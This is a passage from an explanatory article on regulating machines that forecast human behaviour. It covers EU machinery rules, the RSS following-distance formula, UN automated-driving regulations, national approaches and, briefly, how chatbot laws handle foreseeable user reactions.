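which is only 6 cm more than the forecast would have allowed, and the person can still walk straight at the robot.

A learned forecast is still useful outside the safety check. If the model predicts that a worker will reach for a bin on the left, the planner can send the arm to the right and avoid a stop. When the forecast is wrong, the distance monitor stops the arm and the factory loses a few seconds of work. *HumanHalo*'s drone used its forecasts in much the same way.

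### Learned safety functions in the EU

Stricter European Union rules for learned systems that carry out the safety check themselves will apply from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers can certify most machinery themselves, but an independent body must assess whether safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" meet the requirements. If a machine has such a system built in, the independent body must assess that system but not the rest of the machine.

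The regulation also bars a self-evolving control system from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it requires that the machine can be corrected at any time. Where software carries out a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. After an accident, investigators could use these records to find out what the system had forecast. The robotaxi recall filings don't give the public this information.

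None of these rules sets a required accuracy for forecasts of human movement, so the assessor has to decide how much evidence is enough. For comparison, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 usually required a safety function to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that made one forecast a second would make 3.6 billion forecasts in that time. Engineers devised the requirement for equipment faults, and many wrong forecasts would be harmless, but no realistic set of recordings of workers could show that a robot's forecasts were that reliable.

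The phrase "self-evolving" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a predictor that keeps learning while it is used in the factory, but a manufacturer might argue that it doesn't cover a neural network whose settings are fixed before sale, even though that network can make the same mistakes about people.

### What drivers might reasonably do

An automated car can't plan for every physically possible action by other road users, because any oncoming driver could swerve into it. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, therefore deals with "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), a survey of automated driving, lists it as a standard on the assumptions in mathematical models of safety-related vehicle behaviour. For common situations, such as following another car or crossing a junction, the standard identifies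 which assumptions a developer must make about other road users, including how fast they might go, how hard they might brake or accelerate and how long they might take to respond.

The standard leaves the values to developers and regulators. This makes some sense because traffic differs between countries, but two companies' vehicles can follow the standard and still drive with very different margins.

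Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, shows how much the values matter. It gives the minimum distance at which one car can safely follow another:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front driver might suddenly brake as hard as $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, might still be accelerating at $a$ during that time, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. If the calculated minimum distance is negative, it is set to zero.

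Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car. If the front driver might brake at 8 m/s², the distance is

$$10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ m}.$$

If a predictor forecasts that the front driver will brake no harder than 4 m/s², the last term doubles to 50 m and the distance falls to about 15 m. As in the factory, one optimistic assumption about a person removes more than half the gap. If the front driver then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car manages only 4 m/s², it hits the front car at a relative speed of about 12 m/s (26 mph). The rear car could still avoid the crash by also braking at 8 m/s², so the danger depends partly on how cautiously the designers estimated its braking.

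A 40 m gap also encourages other drivers to cut in, which is one way people can take advantage of a cautious machine. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in too closely is responsible for the danger, but the automated car still has to restore the gap. The proposal's central guarantee is that a car that obeys the rules will never cause a crash, provided that its sensors work and its assumptions hold, though it could still be involved in one.

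RSS also treats right of way as something other drivers give, so a car must not proceed just because it has priority if another driver doesn't yield. This rule would help when the other driver visibly keeps coming, but it would not have settled what the car should do before Zoox's crash in Las Vegas, where the other driver stopped to yield.

### A model driver on the motorway

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. It compares the system with a "competent and careful" human driver. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication from the European Commission's research centre, the regulation provides two driver models for three types of motorway event. These models separate crashes the system should avoid from those nobody could reasonably expect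 it to avoid.

In one of the models, a careful driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk after another car moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, and a further 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If a car cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the driver brakes, 5.5 m while the braking builds up and 3.9 m after that. The crash counts as preventable if the gap was at least 21 m when the other car began to drift over.

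These numbers make the benchmark easy to check, but they specify how well the automated car must respond, not what it may assume about the driver cutting in. They can also set the standard too low. An automated car that starts braking after 0.2 s needs only about 11.5 m, so it could avoid many crashes that the model treats as unavoidable. The second model is closer to how good drivers behave, because it starts to slow gently before the danger becomes acute.

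Motorways suit this method because few kinds of event happen on them and there are almost no pedestrians. The regulation also requires the car to start bringing itself to a stop if the person in the driver's seat doesn't take over within about 10 seconds of a request.

### The new UN rules

The UN's vehicle-standards forum has since approved two sets of rules for automated driving in general, with nearly identical technical requirements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they differ in legal force. A UN Regulation, made under a 1958 agreement, binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. Those countries also recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation, made under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, is a template that each country may choose to adopt.

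Countries including the United States, China and Japan established the completed template by consensus on 24 June 2026, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The binding regulation, number 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. News reports in June, such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), described the rules as adopted, but a period for objections followed the vote. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls the text a draft and gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027.

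The text contains strong general duties. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft template, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If the system can't avoid a collision, it must try to make the collision less severe. But Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements, so there is no counterpart to the factory's 1.6 m/s and no formula for a following distance.

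Manufacturers must instead show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, the phrase used in Regulation 157. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general point of comparison. Each manufacturer would explain how it had applied the idea, and could use a model driver, data on real drivers, a set of required behaviours or a combination of these. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected to the draft's use of the phrase and asked for requirements that people can assess and verify. The objection is reasonable, although carmakers have an interest in limiting their obligations. A company and a regulator could disagree about whether a careful driver would have expected the other car to stop, and the text contains no number that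 would settle the disagreement.

### What a safety case must show about people

The manufacturer makes its argument in a safety case, a structured set of claims with the reasoning and evidence for each. For a car like Zoox's, one claim might be that it can safely pass a driver creeping out of a driveway. The evidence could include how often such drivers stop, how confident the predictor is that they will continue, and what the car does in closed-loop tests when they stop anyway. Asking for those test results would have given a regulator a good chance of finding the fault before the crash, which a high average accuracy would probably have hidden.

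According to Inside Global Tech, regulators will audit manufacturers' scenario analyses to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and may also ask for demonstrations or further tests. Manufacturers must justify their simulations, monitor the cars in use and report serious events. They must also describe the other road users and traffic in the operational design domain. The text includes a table of pedestrian, cyclist and animal behaviours.

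How much the manufacturer may expect of those people is less settled. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* distinguishes people who know the traffic rules from children and animals, who can't be expected to respond predictably to a vehicle's signals. The safety case would have to allow for both. A car can't merge into dense traffic without relying on some drivers to slow down, so the safety case should also show what the car does if a driver doesn't make room.

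GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes wording that refers to conditions with no new behaviours, traffic density or types of moving object. This seems to mean that existing evidence is no longer enough once people behave differently. If so, a manufacturer would have to look for changes caused by its own cars, such as drivers leaving shorter gaps ahead of them.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan to consider the guidance in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027, so the binding regulation will probably take effect before the guidance is final. The working group's next meeting, from 7 to 11 December, will cover the status of the guidance and a report on the safety-case provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

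Cars that use a single neural network to turn camera images into steering will be a hard test of this approach. Such a network may have no separate predictor, so its engineers can't simply look up what it forecast. Japan, in a summary of governments' and companies' views listed by GlobalAutoRegs, reports that most of them consider the new framework generally suitable for these systems and don't want to treat them as a special case. They also recognise the need to explain why a system failed. A closed-loop test can show that such a car crashes when another driver stops, but not whether it failed to predict the stop or predicted it and responded badly.

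### How countries are applying these ideas

The United States has no federal safety rule in force for automated driving. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (January 2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the draft template and on any conflict with existing American standards. American law requires those standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case. Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the template into its own rules.

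The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, available in consolidated form on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the tests in the draft rules for concentrating on other vehicles and paying too little attention to pedestrians and cyclists in cities.

China has gone further towards detailed requirements. Its representative told the UN working party that the national standard would build on the draft template and add provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). China published the mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

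### Why cars can't simply use the factory rule

If regulators gave cars a fixed limit like the one for robot arms, city traffic would almost come to a halt. A car at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) that takes 0.5 s to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 2.7 s. A pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.4 m in that time, so the car would have to slow for almost everyone on the pavement. To stop before someone 1.5 m from its path could step into it, the car could drive at no more than about 2.6 m/s (6 mph).

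Stopping is also safer in a factory than on the road. A robot arm that stops unnecessarily usually only delays work, whereas needless braking by Zoox's cars led to rear-end crashes. A factory can therefore adopt the simple rule that a forecast of what people will do may make the robot more cautious but never less. A car that follows the same rule still has to determine which action is more cautious.

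Fixed limits still have a large advantage. An inspector can measure how long a robot takes to stop, calculate the gap required and check it with a tape measure. Checking a learned forecast takes thousands of examples, and the result may no longer hold after a software update or once people get used to the machine. The 1.6 m/s limit depends less on workers' habits, since using the robot for a year won't make them walk much faster.

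Workers can still exceed the published limit. A worker who runs towards the arm at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in 0.4 s, so the required distance would be 1.65 m instead of 1.09 m. The limit is a judgement about what people normally do, and managers have to support it by keeping people from running near the robot, which robotaxi companies cannot do with pedestrians.

The most dependable limits for cars come from physics. Tyres and brakes limit how hard the driver ahead can brake, whatever that driver has learned about automated cars. Physics doesn't guarantee that a driver will yield, finish a turn or stay in a lane. A regulator could reasonably set the physical limits and require evidence for the assumptions about conduct, including a test of what the car does when each assumption is false. RSS and IEEE 2846 provide much of the structure for this. The UN rules allow a manufacturer to use that structure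 in a safety case, but don't require the manufacturer to publish the values it chose.

### Chatbots

No comparable rule limits what a chatbot may assume about how its user will react. The closest laws deal with particular dangers. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York has a similar requirement. Neither law covers how a user might respond to the referral or what the chatbot should do if the user refuses help.

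The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age or disability. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but an ordinary general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside that class. The ban on manipulation doesn't cover a chatbot that tells a child to microwave a bowl without asking what the bowl is made of, because the chatbot isn't manipulating the child.

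Product liability law comes closer to covering this case. New EU rules that apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 explicitly include software. Courts will consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it was defective. A parent could argue that any developer should have expected a child to use a metal bowl. But the court would rule on that only after someone had been hurt, and no inspector would have checked the assumption beforehand.

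The harm from a chatbot depends on what people believe and decide, so a rule for chatbots couldn't use a walking speed. It could require developers to test their chatbots against a published list of reactions to risky advice, such as a user who skips a step, misunderstands a warning, or says they followed an instruction when they didn't. The list would be easy to check but inevitably incomplete. Regulators could extend it after each serious incident if companies had to report such incidents.
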